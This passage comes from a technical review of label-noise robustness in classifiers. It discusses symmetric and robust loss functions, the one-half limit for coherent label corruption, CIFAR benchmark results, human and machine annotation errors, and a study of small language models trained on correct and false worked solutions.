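corrupted risk = ηC/(K−1) + (1 − ηK/(K−1)) × clean risk.

The corrupted risk is therefore a linear function of the clean risk, with a positive slope as long as η is below (K−1)/K. Classifiers then rank in the same order under both risks, so the same classifier minimises both. With ten classes and 50% corruption, every difference in risk between classifiers shrinks to 44% of its clean size. The proof assumes nothing about the images or the classifiers, so it holds even when the images are ambiguous or the classifiers are too simple to fit the data well.

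Cross-entropy can also lead to the right classes. Hou and colleagues studied a model in which a share λ of the labels is redrawn from one fixed distribution. They prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible classifier, both cross-entropy and squared error recover every class if

λ < 1/(1 + α_max − α_min),

where α_max and α_min are the largest and smallest probabilities in that distribution. The condition always holds when λ is below one half. What symmetry adds is a guarantee for classifiers that can't reproduce the observed-label distribution exactly.

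The theorem about mean absolute error doesn't guarantee that a network won't memorise wrong labels, because it concerns average loss over unlimited data. A network that memorises a fixed training set has a mean absolute error of zero on it, wrong labels included. Ghosh and colleagues also prove a result for finite data, but its error term shrinks only when there are many examples relative to the classifier's flexibility, so the result isn't useful for a network large enough to fit any labels. If such a network resists wrong labels in practice, it does so because of how training proceeds.

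### Class-dependent corruption

In the proof for random corruption, C − L(y) can replace the sum over wrong labels only because every wrong label has the same weight, η/(K−1). Under coherent corruption, one wrong label has all the weight, so the corrupted risk depends on both the clean risk and which wrong class receives the network's remaining probability.

Ghosh and colleagues prove a second theorem for corruption that depends on the class. It needs a symmetric loss and three further conditions:

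- in every class, each wrong label is rarer than the right one;
- some classifier has a clean risk of zero;
- the loss is never negative and never exceeds C/(K−1).

The proof eliminates L(y) instead of the wrong labels' losses. With η_y as the corruption rate of class y, the expected loss becomes

C(1−η_y) − sum over wrong labels j of (1 − η_y − T_yj) L(j).

The first condition makes every bracket positive, so the expected loss falls as the losses on the wrong labels rise. Each of those losses is at most C/(K−1). A classifier with zero clean risk has L(y) = 0, so its losses on the K−1 wrong labels add up to C. Each must therefore equal the maximum, C/(K−1), so no classifier can have a lower corrupted risk.

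Under coherent corruption the bracket for the wrong target is 1−2η, which is positive only below the plurality limit of one half. Mean absolute error makes this easy to see. For a clear image of class y with wrong target w, the average loss is

2 − 2[(1−η)p_y + ηp_w].

At 40% corruption, the average loss is 0.8 if the network is certain of the right class and 1.2 if it is certain of the wrong one. At 60%, these values are reversed. At exactly 50%, the average loss is 1.0 however the network divides the probability between the two classes, so minimizing it doesn't favor either class.

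### When the clean risk cannot reach zero

A softmax output approaches 1 without reaching it, so a network can only come close to zero risk, but this gap is harmless. It is a more serious problem when images are ambiguous or the network can't separate the classes, because the lowest clean risk ρ is then well above zero.

Ghosh and colleagues show that when the error rate varies from image to image but the wrong labels are random, the chosen classifier's clean risk is at most ρ/(1 − Kη_max/(K−1)), where η_max is the highest error rate for any image. With ten classes, this bound is 2.25ρ if η_max is 50% and 9ρ if it is 80%. Their theorem for class-dependent corruption has no equivalent bound.

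For mean absolute error and a full permutation, a short calculation provides one. If a classifier has clean risk R, its corrupted risk must lie between 2η + (1−2η)R, when all its missing probability goes to the wrong target, and 2η + (1−η)R, when none does. Comparing the classifier with the lowest corrupted risk to the one with the lowest clean risk gives

R ≤ ρ(1−η)/(1−2η), for η below one half.

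The factor is 1.3 at 20% corruption, 3 at 40% and 5.5 at 45%. Under random corruption at one constant rate, it stays at 1 up to the limit.

An image that is 55% cat and 45% dog reaches this bound at a corruption rate of about 15%, where a cycle from cat to dog to frog makes "dog" its most common label. The lowest clean risk for the image is 0.9, but minimising the corrupted risk gives a clean risk of 1.1. The ratio, 1.22, equals the bound at that rate. A symmetric loss therefore doesn't prevent the early reversals that coherent corruption causes on ambiguous images.

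Robust losses such as mean absolute error also give up usable probabilities. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) contrasts them with proper losses such as cross-entropy, which under noise are minimized by predicting the distribution of observed labels. Mean absolute error is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the most common label, so the ideal output for an ambiguous cat image is 100% for that label, even on clean data.

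### Why mean absolute error trains slowly

Cross-entropy raises the score of an example's label in proportion to 1−p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that label. Mean absolute error, halved here so that it equals 1−p, raises the score in proportion to p(1−p). The extra factor of p almost removes the influence of labels with low p. Many of those labels are wrong, but at the start of training every label has a low probability, so correct labels also have little influence.

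Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu introduced generalised cross-entropy, (1−p^q)/q, in 2018. It approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and equals half the mean absolute error at q = 1. Its push is p^q(1−p). The table uses q = 0.7 as an example.

| Probability of the label | Cross-entropy | Generalised, q = 0.7 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
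| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

An untrained network gives each label a probability of about 0.1 with ten classes and 0.01 with a hundred. With a hundred classes, the gradient of mean absolute error on the label's logit is about a hundredth of the cross-entropy gradient. Raising the learning rate only partly helps, because the gradient of mean absolute error grows about 25-fold as the label's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5.

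Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy is lost on clean data when mean absolute error replaces cross-entropy. On clean CIFAR-100, a 34-layer ResNet reached 77.3% with cross-entropy and 16.7% with mean absolute error. On clean CIFAR-10, a smaller network reached 93.5% and 88.8%, respectively. With 60% random label corruption on CIFAR-10, mean absolute error did better, reaching 77.3% compared with 51.9% for cross-entropy.

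On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise at a stated rate of 40%, which changes 20% of all labels, mean absolute error again did worse than cross-entropy, with 58.7% accuracy against 75.4%. The theorem covers this case in principle, since the right label is still the most common in every class. The weak push from mean absolute error may explain the result. Suppose 40% of cats are labeled "dog", and early in training the network gives a group of cats a probability of 0.05 for "cat" and 0.90 for "dog". Cross-entropy pushes the cat score up by 0.55 and the dog score down by 0.50. Mean absolute error pushes the cat score up by 0.0105 and the dog score up by 0.0090, so it closes the gap between the scores about 700 times more slowly. Training may therefore end before the network corrects an early preference for the wrong label.

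A loss function's boundedness may matter as much as its symmetry. In their 2017 tests, Ghosh and colleagues also trained with squared error, which isn't symmetric but whose sum over all K labels is bounded between K−1 and 2K−2. At 60% random corruption on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 52.6% with squared error, 53.3% with mean absolute error and 30.8% with cross-entropy. On their text datasets, however, squared error was often no better than cross-entropy.

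### Trading tolerance for easier fitting

Later losses are meant to keep the tolerance of mean absolute error while fitting the data faster. Generalised cross-entropy does this by giving up part of the guarantee. For a group of similar images, the average loss is lowest when each class's predicted probability is proportional to its observed share of the labels raised to the power 1/(1−q). If 60% of the labels are "cat" and 40% "dog", the best prediction for "cat" is 60% with cross-entropy, 79% with generalised cross-entropy at q = 0.7, and 100% with mean absolute error. "Cat" ranks first under all three losses, and "dog" would if the shares were reversed.

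*Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) makes any loss symmetric by dividing it by the sum of its values over all K labels, so that the normalised values always add up to 1. However, a network can lower the normalised loss by increasing that sum instead of raising the label's probability. For example, if a network gives an image labelled "cat" probabilities of 0.50 for cat and 0.25 each for dog and frog, the normalised cross-entropy is 0.20. Changing the dog probability to 0.49 and the frog probability to 0.01 lowers it to 0.12, although the cat probability is still 0.50.

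This also breaks the third condition of the class-dependent theorem. In the second prediction, the loss for the label "frog" is 0.77, above the maximum of 0.5 permitted for three classes. If 40% of cats are labelled "dog", that undecided prediction has an average loss of 0.12, while a prediction of 98% cat has an average loss of 0.20. Minimising normalised cross-entropy alone can therefore leave a network undecided between the right class and the coherent target, even when fewer than half of the class's labels are corrupted.

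The 2020 paper's remedy adds a second loss. A loss is called active if it explicitly raises only the label's probability, and passive if it also explicitly lowers the others. Normalised cross-entropy is active, while mean absolute error and its multiple, reverse cross-entropy, are passive. A weighted sum of two symmetric losses is still symmetric. In the example above, adding mean absolute error with equal weight gives 1.12 for the undecided prediction and 1.02 for the confident one, so the right class has the lower loss again.

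Several later losses keep this two-part design. *Active Negative Loss* (2024) replaces the passive part with a normalised loss on the classes other than the label. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives both parts from a single measure of the distance between distributions.

In *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) relaxed the symmetry condition. They call a loss asymmetric if its weighted average over the labels is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the label with the largest weight. Mean absolute error has this property for any weights. Other losses have it only if the ratio of the correct label's frequency to that of the next most common label is above a minimum, which depends on how curved the loss is.

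One asymmetric loss shifts generalised cross-entropy by a constant a, giving [(a+1)^q − (a+p)^q]/q, where p is the predicted probability of the given label. For q below 1, it is asymmetric if the ratio of correct labels to the most common wrong label is at least ((a+1)/a)^(1−q). With ten classes, this ratio is 2.25 under 80% random corruption but only 1.5 under 40% coherent corruption. At q = 0.5, meeting the condition requires a to be at least 0.25 for the random case and 0.8 for the coherent case. Raising a makes the loss closer to linear and more tolerant of noise but slower to fit, so tolerating the coherent corruption slows fitting more, even at half the corruption rate.

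The asymmetric losses had the same trouble as mean absolute error when used alone in those 2021 experiments. On CIFAR-10, one of them scored 84.9% at a stated asymmetric noise rate of 30% but 56.3% at 40%. Cross-entropy scored 74.7% at the higher rate. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to underfitting. Another possibility is that the network misclassified nearly all the images in about three of the five corrupted classes, since each class accounts for ten percentage points of accuracy. The same loss scored 79.3% when combined with normalised cross-entropy.

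### Subtracting the average loss

Lemire Paquin and colleagues make a loss symmetric by subtraction instead of division. They subtract the average of the losses for all K labels from the loss for the observed label, so the new values for the K labels always add up to zero. Applied to cross-entropy, this gives −z_y + (z_1 + … + z_K)/K, where y is the observed label and z_j is the network's score for class j before the softmax. They call this the multi-class unhinged loss and prove that, up to scaling and under mild assumptions, it is the only convex symmetric loss. A convex loss has no local minima worse than the global minimum in which training can get stuck, at least as a function of the scores.

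This loss has a constant gradient with respect to the scores, in the same direction as cross-entropy's gradient in an untrained network. The loss can therefore fall without limit as the scores grow, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues rescale each image's vector of scores to a fixed length. For a group of similar images, the average loss is then lowest when each score is proportional to the label's observed share minus 1/K. The most common label still gets the highest score, so the limit for coherent corruption remains one half.

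Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, arrived at nearly the same construction. They subtract a multiple a of the summed losses for the other K−1 labels, and prove that the result is symmetric when a = 1/(K−1). At that value, it equals K/(K−1) times the subtraction above. They add a second term that compares the label's probability with each other class's probability separately. They hypothesise that a network fitting one wrong label also raises the probabilities of unrelated classes, so this term is meant to penalise memorising more heavily.

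### A loss based on the determinant

The losses so far all rely on the right label being the most common. Xu, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *L_DMI*, proposed one that doesn't. For a batch of images, they build a K×K table U that compares the network's outputs with the observed labels. To get the entry for output c and label j, they add up the predicted probabilities of c for the images with label j, then divide by the batch size. The loss is −log |det U|. When the outputs are unrelated to the labels, the determinant is zero and the loss is infinite.

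Corruption that depends only on the true class multiplies the expected table by T. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so

loss on corrupted labels = loss on clean labels − log |det T|.

The last term shifts the loss by the same amount for every classifier, so the two losses rank all classifiers identically as long as T has an inverse. For a ten-class cycle, |det T| is |(1−η)^10 − η^10|, which is zero only at exactly 50% corruption. The shift is 5.1 at both 40% and 60% corruption, compared with 5.3 for random corruption at 40%.

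Ordinary mutual information can rank classifiers differently on clean and corrupted labels. Xu and colleagues give an example of two classifiers for a two-class problem. The first has more mutual information than the second with the clean labels, but slightly less with the corrupted ones. The determinants for the two classifiers are 0.05 and 0.04 on clean labels and 0.020 and 0.016 on corrupted labels, so the first ranks higher in both cases.

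The drawback is that the loss can't determine which output belongs to which class. Swapping the network's "cat" and "dog" outputs swaps two rows of U, which changes the sign of the determinant but not its size, so the loss stays the same. A network that separates all ten classes perfectly has the same loss however its outputs are matched to the class names. The loss avoids the one-half limit because it doesn't depend on this matching, which corrupted labels alone can't determine.

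Xu and colleagues first train the network with cross-entropy, which follows the most common labels, to match each output to a class name. Their CIFAR-10 rule is the usual five-class map without the change from dog to cat, so a stated rate r changes 0.4r of all labels. Accuracy with the determinant loss fell slowly as r rose, while generalised cross-entropy did well until most labels in the affected classes were wrong, and then failed. Names are easier to match correctly under this rule than under a full cycle, because dogs keep their label. Even when most cats are labelled "dog", the "cat" output is the only one left for them. In a full cycle with r above 50%, pretraining would give every class the name of the next class in the cycle.

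The determinant is also hard to estimate with many classes. If a batch contains no example of some label, one column of U is all zeros and the loss is infinite. Xu and colleagues used batches of 128 or 256 examples and at most 14 classes. With 100 equally common labels, a random batch of 256 would lack about eight of them on average. The method suits problems with few classes. *From Noisy Historical Maps to Time-Series Oil Palm Mapping Without Annotation* (2026) uses it with two classes to train a satellite mapping network on labels ten times coarser than its images.

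### Current results on CIFAR

Hu and Ma's tables from July 2026 compare many of these losses under the same training settings, with three runs each. Their cross-entropy scores under asymmetric noise almost match those of Wang and colleagues, so the two studies probably used the same corruption rules. Under those rules, the stated noise rates on CIFAR-100 are the actual rates.

In the table, "normalised + reverse" is the 2020 active-passive loss, and "normalised + asymmetric" replaces its passive part with the shifted loss from 2021. The joint asymmetric loss comes from *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025). BEF and BQF are Hu and Ma's own losses, built from an exponential and a quadratic function.

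| Loss, CIFAR-100 | Clean | Random 20% | Coherent 20% | Random 40% | Coherent 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.4 | 57.0 | 58.4 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 64.6 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 57.5 | 41.9 |
| Normalised cross-entropy | 29.5 | 24.7 | 26.1 | 19.4 | 20.5 |
| Normalised + reverse | 68.0 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 58.1 | 42.1 |
| Normalised + asymmetric | 69.0 | 65.2 | 64.1 | 59.5 | 44.4 |
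| Active negative | 70.4 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 61.8 | 45.5 |
| Joint asymmetric | 70.7 | 68.2 | 67.6 | 64.4 | 56.7 |
| BEF | 71.9 | 69.5 | 69.4 | 64.6 | 59.2 |
| BQF | 71.5 | 69.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 | 60.3 |

At 40% random corruption, the older tolerant losses improve on cross-entropy by 17 to 22 points, except for normalised cross-entropy used alone, which hardly fits the data. At 40% coherent corruption, they improve on it by less than four points. This changes with the newest losses: the difference between random and coherent corruption at 40% is about 16 points for the active negative loss, 8 for the joint asymmetric loss, and 4 to 5 for BQF and BEF.

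Part of the remaining gap comes from the training schedule. Most of these comparisons lower the learning rate along a cosine curve. Lemire Paquin and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-100 runs with the rate held constant until the last 5% of training, when they divided it by ten. Their α-MAE loss is a weighted mixture of the unhinged loss and mean absolute error.

| Loss, CIFAR-100 at 40% | Cosine, random | Cosine, coherent | Late drop, random | Late drop, coherent |
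|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 47.8 | 45.5 | 50.6 | 49.1 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 56.4 | 40.2 | 64.1 | 49.0 |
| Active negative | 61.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 52.0 |
| Unhinged | 59.9 | 42.6 | 65.6 | 64.8 |
| α-MAE | 65.9 | 42.0 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

With the late drop in learning rate, the unhinged loss and α-MAE do about equally well under both kinds of corruption, but with the cosine schedule the gaps between the two kinds are 17 and 24 points respectively. This is probably because a high learning rate keeps the network averaging, while a long period at low rates gives it time to fit individual labels. An ideal averaging network would have no gap at 40% corruption. The late drop alone isn't enough to close the gap for every loss, since generalised cross-entropy and the active negative loss still have gaps of 13 to 15 points. Hu and Ma's training curves also show networks memorising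 labels despite a tolerant loss. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with generalised cross-entropy rises quickly, then stalls or falls under several kinds of corruption.

On CIFAR-10, the random rate that matches a stated asymmetric 40% is 20%.

| Loss, CIFAR-10 | Clean | Random, 20% of all labels | Five-class map, 20% of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.4 | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 89.3 | 87.3 | 72.8 |
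| Normalised + reverse | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 |
| Active negative | 91.9 | 89.9 | 77.9 |
| Joint asymmetric | 91.6 | 89.9 | 79.7 |
| BEF | 91.6 | 90.0 | 80.7 |
| BQF | 91.6 | 90.2 | 81.1 |

BQF loses 1.3 points to the random errors and 10.5 to the coherent ones. If the coherent errors harm only the five affected classes, those classes lose about 21 points each on average. Hu and Ma used largely the same settings for every kind of noise in these runs. When they tuned the settings for the coherent errors, BQF rose to 84.2%, recovering about three of the lost points, but this tuning required knowing the kind of corruption in advance.

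## Coherent errors in human labels, machine labels and text

Errors made by people and machines usually fall between random and coherent corruption. In human labels for CIFAR-10, the correct label appears to be much more common than any single wrong label within each class. But real errors cluster on particular kinds of image, and within a cluster a wrong label can outnumber the correct one even when few labels are wrong overall.

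### Human labels for CIFAR

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) hired 747 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images. Three workers labelled each image, and a single worker's answer was wrong about 18% of the time. A majority vote lowered the error rate to 9.0%. The "worst" set, which uses a wrong answer whenever at least one of the three workers gave one, has an error rate of 40.2%. That set selects for mistakes, so the 18% figure is a better guide to ordinary crowd work.

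The paper shows the transition matrices as colour maps without numbers, but its text gives the largest confusion. Workers labelled roughly 25–30% of trucks "automobile" and about as many automobiles "truck". If 30% of trucks are labelled "automobile" and another 10% have other wrong labels, "truck" is still the most common label by 30 percentage points. The errors aren't quite symmetric, because workers chose "automobile" more often than "truck", and "horse" more often than "deer". One-way errors of this kind can change the most common label for ambiguous images at much lower rates than even swaps can.

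The published totals also give a rough measure of how coherent the errors are. Two workers who are both wrong about an image would choose the same label 11% of the time if errors were random, and every time if errors were fully coherent. All three workers chose the correct label for 59.8% of images and the same label for 60.3%, so they agreed on a wrong label for about 0.5%. Together with the error rates of the single answers and the majority vote, this implies that two workers who were both wrong chose the same label roughly a third to a half of the time. The estimate assumes that workers answered independently and that images with two and three wrong answers have a similar spread of errors.

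Errors split equally between two or three wrong classes would agree about that often. However, some of the agreement comes from individual images, since one blurred deer may look like a horse to everyone and another like a dog. The errors across a whole class are probably more spread out than this estimate suggests.

Each CIFAR-100 image was labelled by one worker, who chose one of 20 groups of classes and then a class within that group. The chosen class was wrong for 40.2% of images. For most classes, the wrong labels were concentrated in fewer than four other classes. About 20% of snake images were labelled "worm", and about as many worm images were labelled "snake".

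Pine trees, shrews and streetcars passed the plurality limit. The most common label for each is wrong, so an averaging network would misname them. The label "streetcar" appears only about 200 times in the whole dataset, so at most 40% of the 500 streetcars can have it. The label "man" appears at least 750 times, although some of these labels are arguably right, because many photographs labelled "flatfish" in CIFAR-100 show a man holding the fish.

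About 25% of the human labels were outside the image's true superclass, and another 15% were wrong but inside it. The benchmark rules that move CIFAR-100 labels only within a superclass therefore miss the more common kind of human error.

### The same matrix with different accuracy

A transition matrix describes human errors fully only if every image in a class has the same chance of each wrong label. To test this, Wei and colleagues divided each class into five clusters of similar images and compared how often each label appeared in each cluster. These proportions differed far more than expected by chance in every CIFAR-10 class except automobile. In CIFAR-100 they differed detectably in about half of the classes, but each cluster has only about 100 images, so the test could easily miss a difference.

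They then made synthetic labels with the same matrix as the human ones but spread the errors at random within each class. The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of a 34-layer ResNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 worst, human | Same matrix, synthetic | CIFAR-100, human | Same matrix, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.7 | 86.7 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| Forward correction | 79.8 | 86.9 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
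| Generalised cross-entropy | 80.7 | 87.1 | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| Co-teaching | 83.8 | 85.7 | 60.4 | 59.6 |
| DivideMix | 92.6 | 92.9 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

On CIFAR-10, plain cross-entropy training gives accuracy nine points lower with human label errors than with synthetic errors that have the same rate and transition matrix. Forward correction does little better than plain cross-entropy because it assumes one matrix for all images. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorise the human errors more easily, which they attribute to workers' tendency to mislabel misleading images.

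DivideMix loses almost no accuracy, which suggests that most of the damage comes from memorising wrong labels. A method without clean labels would have trouble reaching 92.6% if a wrong label were the most common one across large groups of similar images. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues estimate that even in the worst set, the right class remains the most likely label for all but about 4% of images.

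Carefully curated datasets have fewer errors, but those errors also follow patterns. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used trained networks to flag suspicious labels in ten datasets. They then had five workers check each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where workers checked only a random sample. They estimate that 0.5% of labels are wrong in the CIFAR-10 test set, 5.9% in CIFAR-100 and 5.8% in the ImageNet validation set. They conclude that most of the errors are systematic, although their search favours such errors because it assumes that mistakes depend on the true class.

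The comparison of networks is stronger evidence. On mislabelled ImageNet images, large networks such as NASNet predicted the original wrong label more often than the small ResNet-18 did, and the corrected label less often. The networks had not trained on these images, so they had probably learned the same mistakes from the training labels.

### Errors confined to part of a class

Drory and colleagues give the example of an annotator who labels every poodle as a cat. If a fifth of the dogs are poodles, 80% of dogs still have the right label, and "dog" leads "cat" by 60 points in the transition matrix. But a new poodle resembles other poodles, which are all labeled "cat", so averaging over similar images gives the wrong answer even with more data.

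The loss of accuracy depends on how tightly the errors cluster. The table gives the accuracy of an ideal averaging network on a class where 20% of the labels are wrong and all the wrong labels are the same. Every row of the table has the same transition matrix.

| Part of the class affected | Wrong labels within that part | Accuracy on the class |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 100% |
| Half | 40% | 100% |
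| 36% | 55% | 64% |
| 25% | 80% | 75% |
| 20% | 100% | 80% |

Coherent errors do the most damage when they make up barely more than half of a cluster's labels, because a bare majority is enough to change the prediction for the whole cluster and leaves more errors for other clusters. In the limit, coherent errors at rate η can reduce accuracy by 2η. No error rate is low enough to guarantee that an averaging network recovers, since any number of errors can form a majority in a small enough cluster.

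Loss correction can't repair the poodle error either. If T gives dogs an 80% chance of the label "dog", only the class cat can explain a group labelled entirely "cat".

Drory and colleagues tested clustered errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used the internal features of a network trained on clean labels to divide each class into k clusters of similar images, then gave every image in one cluster per class the same wrong label. This corrupted about 10% of the labels with ten clusters per class and about 50% with two. They expected accuracy to equal the share of correct labels, because test images fall into the relabelled clusters about as often as training images do.

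With 20% of MNIST labels wrong, accuracy was about 80% when the errors were clustered and nearly 100% when they were spread at random. In the spread case, the wrong labels were also chosen at random. The loss at 20% still comes from the clustering, because coherent errors spread evenly over each class did little harm in the same study until their rate approached 50%.

Oyen and colleagues tested where label errors do the most harm by training a small network on artificial data in which ten classes form partly overlapping clouds of points. Errors did the most harm on the points that most clearly belonged to their class, far from any boundary. Accuracy fell noticeably at error rates of only 10–20%. A group of errors deep inside a class creates a new boundary, while an error near an existing boundary only moves it slightly. When every point was equally likely to be mislabeled and only the choice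 of wrong label depended on the point, the results matched those for ordinary class-dependent corruption.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments show a much weaker effect. They chose which labels to change by measuring how similar each image looked to the neighbouring classes. The table shows the average accuracy of the four methods they tested (CleanLab, MixUp, Co-teaching and symmetric cross-entropy).

| Corruption rate | One wrong class, by class | One wrong class, by image | Two wrong classes, by class | Two wrong classes, by image |
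|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88.1 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 88.3 |
| 40% | 71.6 | 74.3 | 81.7 | 77.0 |
| 60% | 18.1 | 31.6 | 55.9 | 44.8 |

With 20% of labels wrong, image-dependent errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with about 20 points in the MNIST experiment. The drop was probably smaller because this rule makes errors more common for some images without relabelling whole groups.

At higher error rates, an uneven spread of errors makes the decline in accuracy more gradual. With 60% of labels going to one wrong class, some groups of images still have mostly correct labels, so accuracy is 32%, compared with 18% when the errors are spread evenly. With two wrong classes, the correct label would still be the most common if the errors were spread evenly. Uneven errors lower accuracy in this case because a wrong label becomes the most common in some groups.

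### Labels from classifiers shown degraded images

Machine labels can concentrate on a few classes when image quality is poor. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degraded CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise, simulated weather and compression, then had four classifiers label them. Each image received the label given by one randomly chosen classifier. Fifteen kinds of degradation at three levels of severity gave 45 sets of labels, with error rates from 8% to 75%.

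As the damage grew more severe, images from many classes often received the same label, which Islam and colleagues call an attractor class. Heavy pixel noise increased the share of images labelled "frog", and blur often increased the share labelled "cat". Brightening hardly changed the balance of labels on CIFAR-10 but caused many MNIST digits to be labelled "8". Renaming the labels can't separate classes that have merged in this way, whereas it can undo coherent corruption by a permutation, which keeps every label equally common.

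The comparison was an existing benchmark, PL-IDN, whose wrong labels come from weak classifiers shown undamaged images. At error rates of about 11% and 19%, plain training and Co-teaching each performed similarly on both kinds of labels. With 19.4% of labels wrong, Co-teaching reached 84.3% accuracy when trained on labels from snow-covered images and 82.3% when trained on PL-IDN.

The results diverged at high rates. The table shows accuracy after training on undamaged images with each set of labels. The two middle columns show the shares of images from outside the attractor class that have the right label and the attractor's label. These shares follow from the published figures if each true class makes up a tenth of the images.

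| Source of labels (attractor) | Wrong labels | Right label | Attractor label | Plain training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-IDN (truck) | 47.8% | 50% | 12% | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Low contrast (cat) | 47.3% | 50% | 24% | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
| Pixel noise (frog) | 49.2% | 48% | 27% | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
| Pixelation (truck) | 58.2% | 37% | 24% | 46.5 | 27.1 | 37.0 |
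| Glass blur (frog) | 64.6% | 30% | 36% | 41.2 | 21.4 | 29.9 |

PL-IDN and the low-contrast labels have almost the same error rate, but Co-teaching scores 23 points lower on the low-contrast labels than on PL-IDN. Plain training scores only four points lower. Under glass blur, about half of all errors are the label "frog". On average across the other nine classes, "frog" is more common than the correct label.

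Co-teaching keeps the examples with the lowest loss. Early in training a network tends to predict common labels, so examples carrying the attractor's label probably have a low loss whether or not the label is right. In the low-contrast set, only 26% of the images labelled "cat" are cats.

Islam and colleagues argue instead that wrong labels are easy to learn because they can look right on the damaged images. This can't be the main cause under pixel noise, where Co-teaching scored 44.9% when trained on undamaged images and 44.7% when trained on damaged ones. It may matter for low contrast, where training on damaged images lowered accuracy from 42.8% to 22.1%.

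The DivideMix scores are weaker evidence because the method was apparently already working badly in this set-up before the errors became concentrated. On PL-IDN at an error rate of 11%, it reached only 69.2%, compared with 84.4% for plain training. Wei and colleagues got 95.0% from it on human labels with an error rate of 9%.

The severe settings are also a poor model of human labelling. Mild weather effects and mild digital changes such as compression produced the label proportions closest to those of human annotators. Severe degradation is more relevant to systems that use classifiers to label images from bad cameras.

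### Correct and incorrect solutions in a language model

Text can contain coherent errors too, such as a false rule that many documents apply consistently. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on worked solutions to 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. In the main experiments, each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The incorrect solutions either contained random errors or followed one false rule for each type of problem.

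Next-token training resembles classification because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, here about 57 characters, and trains with the same cross-entropy loss. But a solution is a long series of tokens, so there can be many more wrong solutions than there are characters to choose from. Each problem also appears with both a right and a wrong solution, which is closer to redrawn corruption than to a single fixed label.

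Krestnikov measured preference in two ways. Pair accuracy is how often the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one incorrect solution. The correct share is the probability of the correct solution divided by the total probability of the correct solution and every incorrect one that the error generator could produce. If the training data contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, a model that only reproduces the training frequencies has a correct share of 50%.

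| Model size | Pair accuracy, random errors | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule | Correct answers generated, random errors | Correct answers generated, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 31.1% | 20.8% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 52.8% | 35.5% |

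The high pair accuracy largely reflects the plurality effect. Each problem had 12 possible random errors on average. A model that matched the training frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50% and each incorrect one about 4%, so the correct one would win every comparison. If one false rule produced all the errors, each problem would have a single incorrect solution, also at 50%, and the two would tie. Krestnikov treats the division of probability among random errors as a flaw in pair accuracy, because it makes a model appear to prefer the truth when it only matches the training frequencies. The same division explains why random errors harm a classifier less than coherent ones do, since a classifier's accuracy depends only on its top answer.

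The last two columns of the table are closest to classification accuracy. They show how often the model solved new problems correctly when it chose the most likely character at each step. At the largest size, the model trained with one false rule was 67% as accurate as the model trained with random errors. In Peng and Jin's CIFAR-10 experiment at the same corruption rate, the ratio was 48%, but the two tests differ in many ways. None of these language models generated a correct solution to the multi-step arithmetic problems.

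Adding false rules raised accuracy, as spreading errors over more wrong classes does for a classifier. In models with 3.5 million weights, pair accuracy was 47.0% with one false rule, 79.1% with two and 90.1% with ten, even though the correct share didn't rise. In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov took the jump between one and two rules as evidence that models favour whichever set of solutions they can compress into a shorter description, but he has since withdrawn that claim.

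The proportion of incorrect solutions mattered much more when they followed one rule. With four random errors for every correct solution, the largest model still preferred the correct solution in 76% of pairs. In separate runs with one false rule, models preferred the correct solution in 28% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 10% when 80% were. This preference for false solutions when they are the majority matches the 50% limit for coherent label errors.

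The 59.0% share at the largest size is nine points higher than copying frequencies would give, so plurality doesn't fully explain it. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights again showed an advantage of five to seven points against random errors, and their share against one false rule stayed within a point of 50%. The measure is unreliable at the smallest sizes, where a model with 3.5 million weights, trained on similar problems without any errors, still gave about a third of the measured probability to wrong solutions it had never seen.

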